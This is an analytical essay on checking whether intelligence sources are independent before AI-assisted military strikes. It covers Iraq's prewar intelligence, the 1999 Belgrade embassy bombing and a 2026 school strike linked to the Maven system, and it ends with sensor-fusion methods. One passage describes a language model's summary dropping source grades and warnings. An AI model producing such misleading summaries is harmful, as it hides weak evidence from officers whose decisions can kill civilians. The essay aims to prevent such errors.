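| Shared sensor or informant | One informant talks to two officers in different weeks | Two reports with different numbers and dates |
| Shared reference database | An old register wrongly lists the house as the group's property | A register entry, a map label and a target file that all agree |
| Circular reporting | A patrol's report reaches a newspaper, and an open-source team collects the article | A human report and an open-source report |
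| Allied services | Two friendly services pay the same informant and conceal his name | Reports from two countries |
| A nomination that directs the sensors | The software's flag sends a drone to watch this house and no other | Phone records and a video that seem to fit together |
| A language model's summary | Four documents, three of which repeat the first | One sentence saying that several reports place commanders in the house |

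### One informant and almost a hundred reports

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. Nearly all their information about these laboratories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany with the code name Curveball. German officers interviewed him and shared the results with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. In 2005 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that Curveball was a fabricator.

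An analyst who searched in 2002 for reports on mobile laboratories would have found many, each with its own number and date. One liar who kept talking for 20 months would produce as many reports as a group of honest witnesses. The commission described a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where repetition made a few sources look like many.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that four sources had described the laboratories. Curveball was the main one. According to the commission, one of the other three later took back his story. Another was a defector whom an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, had brought to American officials. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts started using it again that summer.

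Tracing reports to their origins may not be enough. The commission reported no link between Curveball and the exile group, so he and the defector were probably separate origins, yet both were wrong. They may have had similar reasons to lie. An asylum seeker and an exile movement both had something to gain from Western governments, and it was widely known what those governments wanted to hear about. If a common motive leads two people to tell the same false story, their errors are related even if they have never met.

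The Iraq estimate concerned a country's weapons rather than a proposed strike, but the four informants would have satisfied a two-source rule twice over. Checking whether each was still in good standing would have removed one of them, while confirming that they were four different people would not have helped.

A rule that counts only supporting sources would also have missed the contrary evidence. Curveball described trucks driving in and out of a building at a site near Baghdad, but satellite pictures showed a wall in their way. Analysts supposed that the wall was temporary or that Iraq had built it to mislead anyone looking at satellite pictures.

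### Circular reporting and allied services

Circular reporting occurs when one report returns by several routes and people count it as several sources, because somebody at each step left out where the information came from. A patrol's report about the house might go into a police bulletin, then into a local newspaper, then into the army's own collection of open-source material. By then it has moved from one intelligence discipline to another, so it would count twice under a rule that counts disciplines.

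Something similar happened with the claim that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service, Italy's by most accounts, sent the CIA reports of a deal. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the same deal. An analyst counting sources would have counted the reports and the documents separately. But in March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that the documents were forgeries, and the Silberman-Robb commission later reported that the earlier reports had been drawn from the same forgeries, so the documents could not corroborate them.

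Exchanges between allies make such loops hard to see. Services seldom tell each other who their informants are, and they usually forbid a recipient to pass a report on without permission. These practices protect lives, but they also let one service rewrite another's report without the final reader finding out. Britain's judgment that Iraq had recently produced biological agents relied on reports about mobile laboratories that had come through a friendly service. The United States relied on the same informant, which is partly why the two governments agreed. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the reports were seriously flawed.

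Allies sometimes agree for other reasons. Butler's review also found that Britain had intelligence from several sources that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and that Britain had not used the forged documents in its assessment. Britain did not publish those sources, so outsiders cannot check how independent they were.

Target lists from partners in an air campaign may also lack independence. Before the war with Iran, the United States and Israel spent thousands of hours building target lists. Many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence, according to an Israeli and an American interviewed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). An American analyst who finds a site on both countries' lists may therefore be seeing one country's judgment twice.

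### A shared database in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and supplied arms, about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target. Its director, George Tenet, explained the error to a House committee that July, but China has never accepted the explanation.

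The CIA had the correct street address for the arms agency, but none of the three maps its officers used showed the building. An officer estimated its position from the numbering on another street and arrived at the embassy instead. Soldiers learn such methods for locating distant points, but Tenet testified that they were totally inappropriate for precision targeting.

Staff then searched databases for any embassy, hospital or other protected place at that spot. The Chinese had moved to a new embassy in 1996, but the databases still listed their old address across the river. American diplomats had visited the new building, yet nobody had entered its location in the databases. Satellite pictures showed no flag or other marking that identified it as an embassy. Later, reviewers compared the coordinates in the target file with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, so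 the two matched. Tenet called this process circular.

Only the officer's estimate supported the claim that this building was the arms agency's headquarters. The matching database entry repeated that estimate. Several searches came back clean, but they would have done so whether the building housed the arms agency, an unlisted embassy or flats. The satellite picture did not show who worked inside. To a commander who saw all this alongside the CIA file, the target could still look thoroughly checked.

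Staff had only one source for the building's identity, so a rule requiring two separate sources would probably have stopped the strike, while a rule requiring only a certain number of checks would have allowed it. Looking for a second source might also have led staff to an intelligence officer who already suspected that the building was the wrong one. He had telephoned colleagues about it, but the mission went ahead.

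### When a nomination directs the sensors

A nomination can lead to cross-cueing, where software flags the house and a drone then watches it but not its neighbours. If the video shows men carrying rockets inside, that is new evidence about how they use the house, even though the phone led the drone there. But a drone will record something suspicious at almost any house if it watches for long enough.

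Suppose men gather at an ordinary house on one night in ten, and at a real meeting place on one night in two. If a drone watches for a single night and sees a gathering, the likelihood ratio is 5 (50% divided by 10%). Now suppose it watches for a week, and the report records only that it saw at least one gathering. If the nights are independent, an ordinary house has a 52% chance of producing that report and a real meeting place has a 99% chance, so the ratio falls to 1.9.

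Most of the information is in the nights without a gathering. Gatherings on four of the seven nights would give a likelihood ratio of about 107, which is very strong evidence for the nomination. A gathering on only one night would give a ratio of about 0.15, which is evidence against it. But a summary that mentions only that a gathering was seen would read the same in both cases, and an analyst looking for a second source would accept it.

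The Silberman-Robb commission found a comparable problem in the evidence on Iraq's chemical weapons. Analysts had seen tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical munitions, and in 2002 they thought this activity was increasing. But satellites were also photographing the suspected sites more often, so some of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

### Language models and the Maven Smart System

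Staff increasingly use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to summarise documents. A summary can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose the file on the house contains the tea server's report, graded B3, an allied service's bulletin that repeats it, a police memo that cites the bulletin, and an analyst's note warning that all three probably come from one woman. A model asked for the main points might answer that multiple reports describe commanders meeting in the house. That would be accurate, but it would leave out the grade, the date of the woman's visit and the analyst's warning.

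Human summarisers made the same mistake in the president's daily briefings about Iraq. But a model can make it for thousands of files a day, and officers can't always call the author to ask what "multiple" refers to. Readers can't tell how much a merged report is worth without knowing how it was merged.

The American company Palantir built the Maven Smart System on its Gotham platform. Maven combines satellite imagery, radar, human intelligence and other feeds, and Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. During planning for the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports public statements by senior officials that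 the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on earlier press reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since an officer could treat a point of interest as a suggested target.

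To show a user everything about one building, software of this kind has to work out which records concern it. An identification number is an obvious way to match records for a site already on file. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations and gives each a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping each entry up to date. If the entry calls a building a naval facility, that label can also appear beside new pictures, on target lists and in summaries. A user may then see the label in all four places, although only one person, perhaps many years ago, decided what the building was.

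### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's ruling system.

The changes at the site are the best-established part of the story because anyone can check the satellite pictures. The Washington Post and experts it consulted found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible by 2017. Brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were visible by 2018, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American press reports. Reuters found the school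 in Iranian business listings.

Reports differ on how American records described the building. One person told The Washington Post that the records identified it as a factory and that it was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not tell whether the missiles had missed the depot or planners had mistaken the school for it. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the United States had classified the building as a naval facility. All of these descriptions are of military or industrial sites, not a school.

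At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry, according to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

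Bloomberg published the most detailed investigation of the Minab school strike in September 2026, citing officials who knew the findings of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account as a chain of failures: old intelligence, a misclassified site, too little time, and heavy reliance on AI.

There had also been alerts that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report that relies on unnamed sources. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school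 strike, report reveals*, adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. American doctrine makes formal vetting of intelligence optional, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

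### What officials have confirmed

Officials have said very little of this publicly under their own names. The officer in charge of the inquiry submitted a first version in April, and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, kept it. An unnamed American official told CNN that the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in July the administration had still not directly accepted blame. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

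The main public official findings come from the United Nations. In September its fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended target and rejected the explanation that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had gone astray, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This is compatible with the leaked account, because a crew can hit the building it aimed at when a database entry is wrong about what that building is.

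The death tolls differ partly because they count different things. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has compared many of them. The UN mission's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the number of children beside it comes from Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026).

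| Who counted | Killed | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in March | At least 175 | Everyone |
| Iranian state media, as CNN gave it in July | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156 | 120 students, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
| UN mission, in September | 157 | Everyone, including more than 120 children |
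| Airwars, in October | At least 157 | People identified by name, including 123 children |

The figure of 168 seems to have changed from a count of all the dead to a count of children alone. The prosecutor corrected an earlier total of 168 dead to 156, while CNN and The New Arab give 168 as the number of children killed. Both cite Iranian state media, so their agreement does not corroborate the figure. Airwars does not accept a government official's list on its own. It looked for independent sources on each of the prosecutor's names and found them for nearly all, which makes the lower figures the most reliable.

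### Maven's part in the strike

Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven to choose targets in the campaign, but not what Maven did with the record for this building. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but AI's role remains unresolved while the Pentagon's inquiry is unpublished. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, given the Pentagon's rules, but it is not evidence that anyone had checked what the building was.

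Other officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets, 凤凰网 reports. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff were counting on a check that Palantir had never promised. They may have assumed that an entry was accurate because Maven had not flagged it, much as officers in 1999 relied on a database search that found no problem.

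Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, blamed people instead. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years, and that human analysts had either missed the changes in the pictures or failed to record them. They thought AI would have been unlikely to miss what a simple internet search could reveal. A former senior defence official also warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI had played a part.

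These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left the entry uncorrected, and if Bloomberg is right, Maven then repeated the error in a recommendation. The software could have done this without malfunctioning, because a system that ranks military sites will rank a school that its records list as one. None of these accounts shows that a language model's summary concealed the 2019 note. According to the Los Angeles Times, the note was in a separate tool and never reached commanders.

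### Whether a second source would have saved the school

If a two-source rule had been in force on 28 February, an officer in a hurry could have cited Maven's recommendation, the entry in the target database and the approved target list. The recommendation and the list probably both relied on the database entry, in which case all three citations came from one record. A rule that required two sources but not their independence would have allowed the strike, and the file would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

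Also asking for a picture might not have been enough. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the walls, separate entrances and play area were already visible. The old picture could have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had examined it to find out what the building was for. An officer who used it just to confirm that a building stood at the coordinates would have found nothing wrong.

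The neighbouring base could also have misled staff. Intercepted calls or a report of sailors at the gate would have been real, separate evidence of military activity in the compound, but staff might have applied it to every building on the old plot. The rule would have had to require two sources for the use of this particular building. If staff had applied it that way and insisted that one source be recent, they would probably have found no second source, and would quite possibly have noticed the football pitch.

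A requirement to look for contradictory intelligence, like the one reported for American strikes in Yemen, would have been a useful addition. But a search of the target database would not have found the 2019 note, so staff would also have had to search the unconnected systems or look up the address online.

Even the strict two-source rule would have worked only if commanders obeyed it. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had a safeguard against old intelligence, and senior officers overrode it to get targets out faster. They could have waived the two-source rule for the same reason.

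## Ways to test whether sources are independent

A commander following a strict two-source rule has to find out whether the two sources in a file are independent. Staff can trace each report to its origin, keep one kind of intelligence away from the software, remove sources one at a time to see what depends on them, or compare the sources' past mistakes. Engineers who combine sensor readings can instead assume that the readings may overlap and claim less certainty.

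### Tracing reports to their origins

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or programs did to it. To trace it, staff need every report that supports the nomination, along with any notes its author made on sourcing. They take one claim, such as that commanders meet in a particular house, and ask how each author learned it. If an author relied on another report, they ask the same question about that report, and continue until they reach a person who saw something or a device that recorded it. Then they count those people and devices.

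| Report | How its author learned that commanders meet there | First origin |
|---|---|---|
| Army interview | An informant served them tea | Tea server |
| Allied service's bulletin | The same woman, under another code name | Tea server |
| Police memo | The allied bulletin | Tea server |
| Newspaper article | A policeman who had read the memo | Tea server |
| Patrol's notes | A neighbour saw the commanders arrive | Neighbour |

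The five reports trace back to two people, the neighbour and the tea server. Staff should then ask whether the neighbour saw the commanders herself or heard about them from the tea server. If she heard about them from the tea server, all five reports have a single origin. Staff also need to check whether any of the reports were among the software's inputs. If the police memo was, the tea server's account would not be independent of the nomination.

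Some reports have several origins. One summary might combine the tea server's story with the phone records, and another might combine the same phone records with a drone video. Together the summaries have three origins, but they are not independent because both use the phone records.

Staff often can't trace every report to its origin. If the allied service won't say who its informant is, they can establish only that the five reports have either two or three origins. To be honest about this uncertainty, staff should record both numbers. Under a strict rule, they would count only two origins.

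American agencies already have sourcing standards that help analysts check whether sources are independent. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, tells analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. It also strongly encourages a summary of all the sources that notes which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". According to Pangea Research, a 2024 supplement on open sources covers how to document the use of an AI tool and how to handle data that a commercial provider has repackaged.

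These standards fall well short of testing whether sources are independent. Under the directive, a document, a database or a tweet can count as a source, so an analyst who cited all five reports on the house could correctly list five sources. The citation for a foreign service's report may name only the country. The directive also applies only to the types of product that agencies have listed, which might not include a combat unit's target file. In a crisis, or during time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, agencies may send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it up to 30 days later, when the house may already have been destroyed.

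Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to tracing sources. The New York Times (2004) reported a speech by Jami Miscik, a senior CIA official, about the agency's prewar intelligence on Iraq. An internal review had found that single sources appeared under different descriptions, which made analysts more likely to see corroboration where there was none. Other officials told the paper that the details kept from analysts included some sources' links to exile organisations.

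An agency can let targeting staff check whether two reports come from the same informant without revealing the informant's name. It could give each informant a code number that stays the same in every report, or a small office that knows the names could do the check for the staff. A single answer from that office reveals little, although somebody who asked often enough might work out who an informant was. Checking is much harder between allies, because neither service's office knows the other's informants.

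Even tracing every report back to its origin shows only whether reports share an origin, so it would not have revealed any motive shared by Curveball and the Iraqi exile group's defector.

### Withholding a discipline from the software

Tracing sources is slow, but an army can avoid some of it by deciding in advance to keep certain kinds of intelligence out of the software. Suppose it excludes all informants' reports, both in training and in use. If the software then nominates a house, staff know that the nomination didn't draw on any informant's report, without having to check each case.

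Before training the software, the army has to choose which intelligence discipline to withhold from it, and it needs data that staff labelled by discipline before pooling. It also needs access controls, and a log of what the software read so that an auditor can confirm that the controls worked. Informants' reports are a natural choice to withhold when the software nominates houses, since informants can describe what happens indoors. For air-defence radars, it might make more sense to train the software on signals and keep the imagery for checking its nominations.

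Training the software without the informants' reports makes it less accurate, because it has less information. No military seems to have published how much accuracy is lost. An army could measure the loss by training one version with the reports and one without, then testing both on places whose use it already knows.

Withholding a source from the software so that it can serve as an independent check can reduce false approvals, even if the software then makes more false nominations. In the earlier worked example, 10% of nominations were false, the one corroborating source had a 10% chance of repeating the software's data, and 1.7% of approvals were false. Suppose that withholding the informants' reports from the software raises the share of false nominations to 15% but makes those reports fully independent. The false share of approvals then falls to 1.0%. It stays below the original 1.7%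 until about 24% of nominations are false.

In exchange, the army misses more real targets. At 15%, staff confirm 765 real targets in every 1,000 nominations, down from 819, and at 24% they confirm about 680. If the army has few informants, many nominations will also have no one to corroborate them.

Information withheld from the software can still influence it through the training labels, which are the verdicts on past cases that it learns to reproduce. Suppose an informant with a grudge against one family falsely told analysts for years that its houses were meeting places, and analysts labelled them accordingly. The software is never given his reports, but it learns from the labels that the family's calling habits are typical of meeting places. If it nominates a cousin's house and the same informant confirms the nomination, the nomination and the confirmation both come from his original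 lie.

The software's inputs can also contain information from a source that is supposed to be independent of it. The hypothetical house first attracted attention because its phone exchanged calls with numbers that analysts already linked to the armed group. If analysts made some of those links on an informant's word, the software was already relying partly on informants.

To keep informants' claims from influencing the software through its training labels, the army has to trace those labels as it would trace reports. It could drop every label that depends on an informant and keep only those based on what soldiers found when they searched a building. The software would then have fewer examples to learn from, so its accuracy would fall further. An easier precaution is to accept confirmation only from informants recruited after the software was trained, though they may be on the same side of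 the same feud as the earlier informants.

### Removing one source at a time

If the software has already been trained on everything, staff can still find out which sources a particular nomination depends on. They need software that they can rerun and records that carry a label for their origin. They delete one origin, along with everything derived from it, run the program again and note the score. Then they put it back and delete the next. For the house, with a cut-off of 0.7, the results might look like this:

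| What staff remove | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 |
| Map of buildings | 0.85 |
| Register of residents | 0.81 |
| Old reports about the town | 0.78 |
| The phone | 0.22 |

The AI still nominates the target when any input except the phone data is removed. Staff now know that misleading phone data alone could produce a false nomination, and that any second source has to be separate from the phone.

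Engineers usually learn what a robot's sensor contributes in the same way, by turning it off and seeing what gets worse (Graf, 2026, *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*). Graf objects that this test is expensive, has to be repeated for every configuration, and yields a number without showing which part of the estimate each sensor supported. Likewise, the fall in the house's score from 0.87 to 0.22 doesn't show whether the phone supported the claim about the house's use, the claim about its location, or both.

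Copies can make the result misleading. Suppose the software had read three reports that all came from the tea server. Deleting any one would barely change the score, because the other two contain the same story, and the nomination would look robust. Deleting all three would lower the score, but two independent informants would produce a similar pattern, since either could support the nomination without the other. The test cannot distinguish a copy from genuine corroboration because it measures only how much the nomination relies on a source. Staff therefore have to trace the reports to their origins first, then delete all the reports from an origin together.

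Removing origins in pairs would reveal more but take many more runs. With the 179 data feeds that US Central Command's version of Maven had in 2024, staff would need 179 runs to remove each feed singly and 15,931 to remove every pair. The software may also handle missing data wrongly. For example, if it treats missing phone records as a phone that nobody used, the score will fall for the wrong reason. Developers can reduce this problem by training the software on examples with missing data.

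An analyst can roughly test whether sources are independent by crossing out everything that came from one origin and asking whether the rest would justify approval. In the file on the Minab school, crossing out the old database entry would probably have left nothing that identified the building itself as military.

### Comparing past errors

Some sources tend to be wrong about the same nominations without sharing an origin, perhaps because they have a common motive or because a rumour has fooled a whole town. Their past mistakes may reveal this pattern. To check, staff need old nominations that both sources reported on and that later proved right or wrong.

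An army testing whether its sources are independent should separate the nominations that proved false from those that proved true, because even independent sources will agree on most of the true ones. Suppose 200 nominations proved false, and an allied service had wrongly confirmed 20 of them and the army's own informants 10. If the two sources' errors were independent, both would be expected to have confirmed about one of the same false nominations. A much larger overlap would suggest that the sources are not independent.

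| | Informants wrong | Informants right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Ally right | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The ally misjudged 10% of the false nominations. If its errors were unrelated to the informants' errors, it should have misjudged about one of the 10 cases that the informants got wrong, but it misjudged six. Six or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so their errors are almost certainly related.

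In the table, both sources confirmed 3% of the false nominations, but if they were independent, both would have confirmed 0.5%. If both confirm 81% of true nominations, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 27, instead of the 162 that the 0.5% rate would give. A similar table for nominations that proved true would show how often both sources miss the same real target.

Only case-by-case records can show whether two sources are independent. Graf points out that two sensors with identical patterns of error can still be independent, and two with quite different patterns can be closely linked. If staff knew only that the ally wrongly confirms one false nomination in ten and the informants one in twenty, they could not tell whether the two sources are wrong about the same houses.

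Such records are scarce in war, which also makes it hard for armies to calibrate their software's scores. Even the basic facts of a strike may stay in dispute. Before an American strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, a local partner force said there were no civilians in the area, American troops on the ground saw none, and no one could make out any in the drone video. According to Voss, the strike killed between 4 and 64 civilians, depending on the count. All three sources failed, and they may have shared a weakness, such as being unable to see people under cover, but a single case can't establish that.

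A two-source rule makes the surviving records less useful for testing independence. If an army attacks only when both sources agree, every mistaken attack falls in the top left cell of the table, where both sources were wrong. The other three cells contain nominations that staff rejected, and hardly anyone later investigates those.

A small sample can also make dependent sources look independent. Suppose each of two sources wrongly confirms 5% of false nominations. If they are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 1 in 400 false nominations. An army that tests them on 50 nominations known to be false has about an 8% chance of finding no shared errors, even if the sources always make the same mistakes. It might then wrongly conclude that they are independent.

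Exercises can supply cases with known answers, but soldiers playing villagers have no real grudges and spread no real rumours. A better supplement would be for ground troops to later visit a random sample of the nominated targets that were rejected. A few dozen visits would be too few to estimate the rate of shared errors reliably, but finding several such errors would be a serious warning.

### How engineers combine estimates that may overlap

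Engineers have dealt with the same uncertainty for decades. When several vehicles track an object and exchange their estimates, it may be impossible to tell how closely their errors are related. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) lists three main causes of related errors: the vehicles may have shared data, their sensors may interfere with each other, or the object may do something none of their models predicted.

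The danger is double counting. Suppose two cars each measure a van's position along a road, with independent errors of typically 10 metres. The first car sends its estimate to the second, which merges it with its own and sends back the result. The first car merges that result with its original estimate as though the result were entirely new information, and the exchange continues. After four messages, the first car's program calculates a typical error of 3.5 metres. The true typical error is 7.3 metres, slightly larger than if the cars had averaged their two measurements once.

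Some engineers call this double counting "data incest", and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) compares it to the way rumours spread in social networks. In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck shared their estimates of a van's position as the van approached a junction. This worked fairly well at first, but double counting then made the program understate its uncertainty so much that it gave too little weight to new measurements, and its estimate overshot when the van turned.

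Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy in the 1990s, called covariance intersection. It uses the variance of each estimate, which is the square of its typical error. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined estimate x and its variance P are:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer usually chooses it to make P as small as possible. Replacing both w and (1 − w) with 1 would give the ordinary formula for independent estimates. Because the two weights add up to 1, any information the estimates share counts only once.

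If two estimates have variances of 1 and 4, the ordinary formula gives a combined variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection gives 1.6 when w is 0.5. Its best result is 1, when w is 1, which means keeping the better estimate and ignoring the other. *Safe Fusion*, by Gustafsson and Hendeby, describes this approach as very conservative. With only one quantity to estimate, covariance intersection can never give a lower variance than the better estimate alone.

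The caution is justified if the errors might be related. The ordinary formula gives the better estimate a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.2. If their errors always rise and fall together, the true variance of the combined estimate is 1.44, so the formula's variance of 0.8 is far too low. Covariance intersection with w at 0.5 produces the same combined estimate but a variance of 1.6, which is high enough to cover the true value.

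Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and another has the reverse. Combining them gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. This is a better overall position estimate than either radar provides alone, though the variance is twice what it would be if the errors were known to be independent.

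According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the method's guarantee against overconfidence holds however the errors are related. It does require that neither original estimate was overconfident. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a smaller variance when combining two estimates whose relationship is completely unknown, but this isn't necessarily true for three or more. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) notes that how best to use partial knowledge of an overlap is still an active research question.

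### The cautious rule

Covariance intersection works on measurements. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) applies a similar idea to degrees of belief. The paper's cautious rule belongs to Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a report can support a claim to some degree and leave the rest of a person's belief uncommitted.

Suppose two reports each give 0.6 support to the claim that commanders meet in the house, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule, the standard method for combining reports, assumes that they are distinct. It multiplies the uncommitted parts to get 0.16, so support rises to 0.84. The cautious rule takes the smaller uncommitted part. Here both are 0.4, so support stays at 0.6. The cautious rule is therefore idempotent, meaning that combining a report with a copy of itself changes nothing.

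The cautious rule also handles partial overlap. Suppose two summaries both use the tea server's report, which leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Each adds one other report, leaving 0.5 and 0.7 uncommitted respectively, so the summaries leave 0.20 and 0.28 uncommitted. Dempster's rule counts the tea server's report twice and gives support of 0.94, while the cautious rule gives 0.80. Someone who knew exactly what the summaries shared, and that the two additional reports were independent, could justify 0.86.

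The cautious rule sometimes gives a conclusion more support than Dempster's rule does. One of Denœux's examples can be restated with five houses, A to E. One source gives 0.4 support to "A or B" and 0.4 to "B or C". Another gives 0.4 to "B or D" and 0.4 to "B or E". Dempster's rule gives house B support of 0.64, but the cautious rule gives it 0.80. In cases like this, each source's evidence includes a component that lowers belief in B, and the cautious rule discards part of that component.

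### What applies to intelligence reports

If intelligence staff can't find out whether two reports share an origin, they should assume the reports might, as engineers do by default, and give the pair no more weight than the stronger report would have alone.

In the earlier calculation for the house, the tea server's report raised the odds from 6.7 to 1 to about 120 to 1. If nobody knows whether her reports went into the software, the odds should stay at 6.7 to 1. That figure relies on the score, which is stronger evidence than her report. If 2% of the town's houses are meeting places, her report alone would raise the chance that this house is one to 27%. Under a two-source rule, a report that might overlap with the first source would not count as the second source.

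The formulas are much less useful. Covariance intersection needs a reliable variance for each estimate, and a grade such as B3 does not provide one. The method also assumes that errors scatter around the truth, but a liar, or a phone that has changed hands, can be wrong in the same direction every time. Finally, it can average two estimates of a position, but not contradictory claims such as "commanders meet here" and "they do not".

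A car can ignore the weaker of two estimates and still steer by the other, but an officer who disregards a doubtful second report has to refuse approval or wait. Staff will therefore be under pressure to call the report independent.

### What an approving officer could see

An officer with several nominations to decide will not read a diagram of every report's ancestry. A single page could give the results, along with the gaps. For the house, assuming that the ally refuses to identify its informant, it might read:

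| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which origins support the claim that commanders meet here? | The phone, the tea server and a neighbour. The allied bulletin, and the memo and article based on it, do not count because nobody can trace them |
| Which of these did the software use? | The phone. It read no informants' reports, but 60 of its 400 training labels depended on informants |
| What is left without the phone? | The score falls from 0.87 to 0.22. The two women's accounts remain, and the tea server's is three weeks old |
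| Have these kinds of source been wrong together before? | Unknown. Staff have 12 confirmed errors, none of them shared |
| Does anything contradict the claim? | Staff found nothing in the target database or the unconnected archives |
| Who traced the origins? | An intelligence officer from outside the nominating team |
| What is still unresolved? | Whether the neighbour heard the story from the tea server |

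Staff could produce most of this now if someone labelled the data by origin before pooling it. ODNI already asks analysts to note in a summary of sources which ones corroborate or conflict with each other. The answer about past errors will probably remain "unknown" for years, and the page should include that answer.

The unresolved question on the page is more useful to the officer than a single independence score would be. To calculate a score, designers would have to assume how often a source repeats the software's data, which nobody knows. If the rule requires two sources besides the phone, approval of this house depends on whether two women on the same block have talked to each other, and the officer can send someone to ask.

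## Whether a second algorithm counts as a second source

Questioning two neighbours about a target takes time, and the American military has handed more of its checking to software. After the Minab school strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

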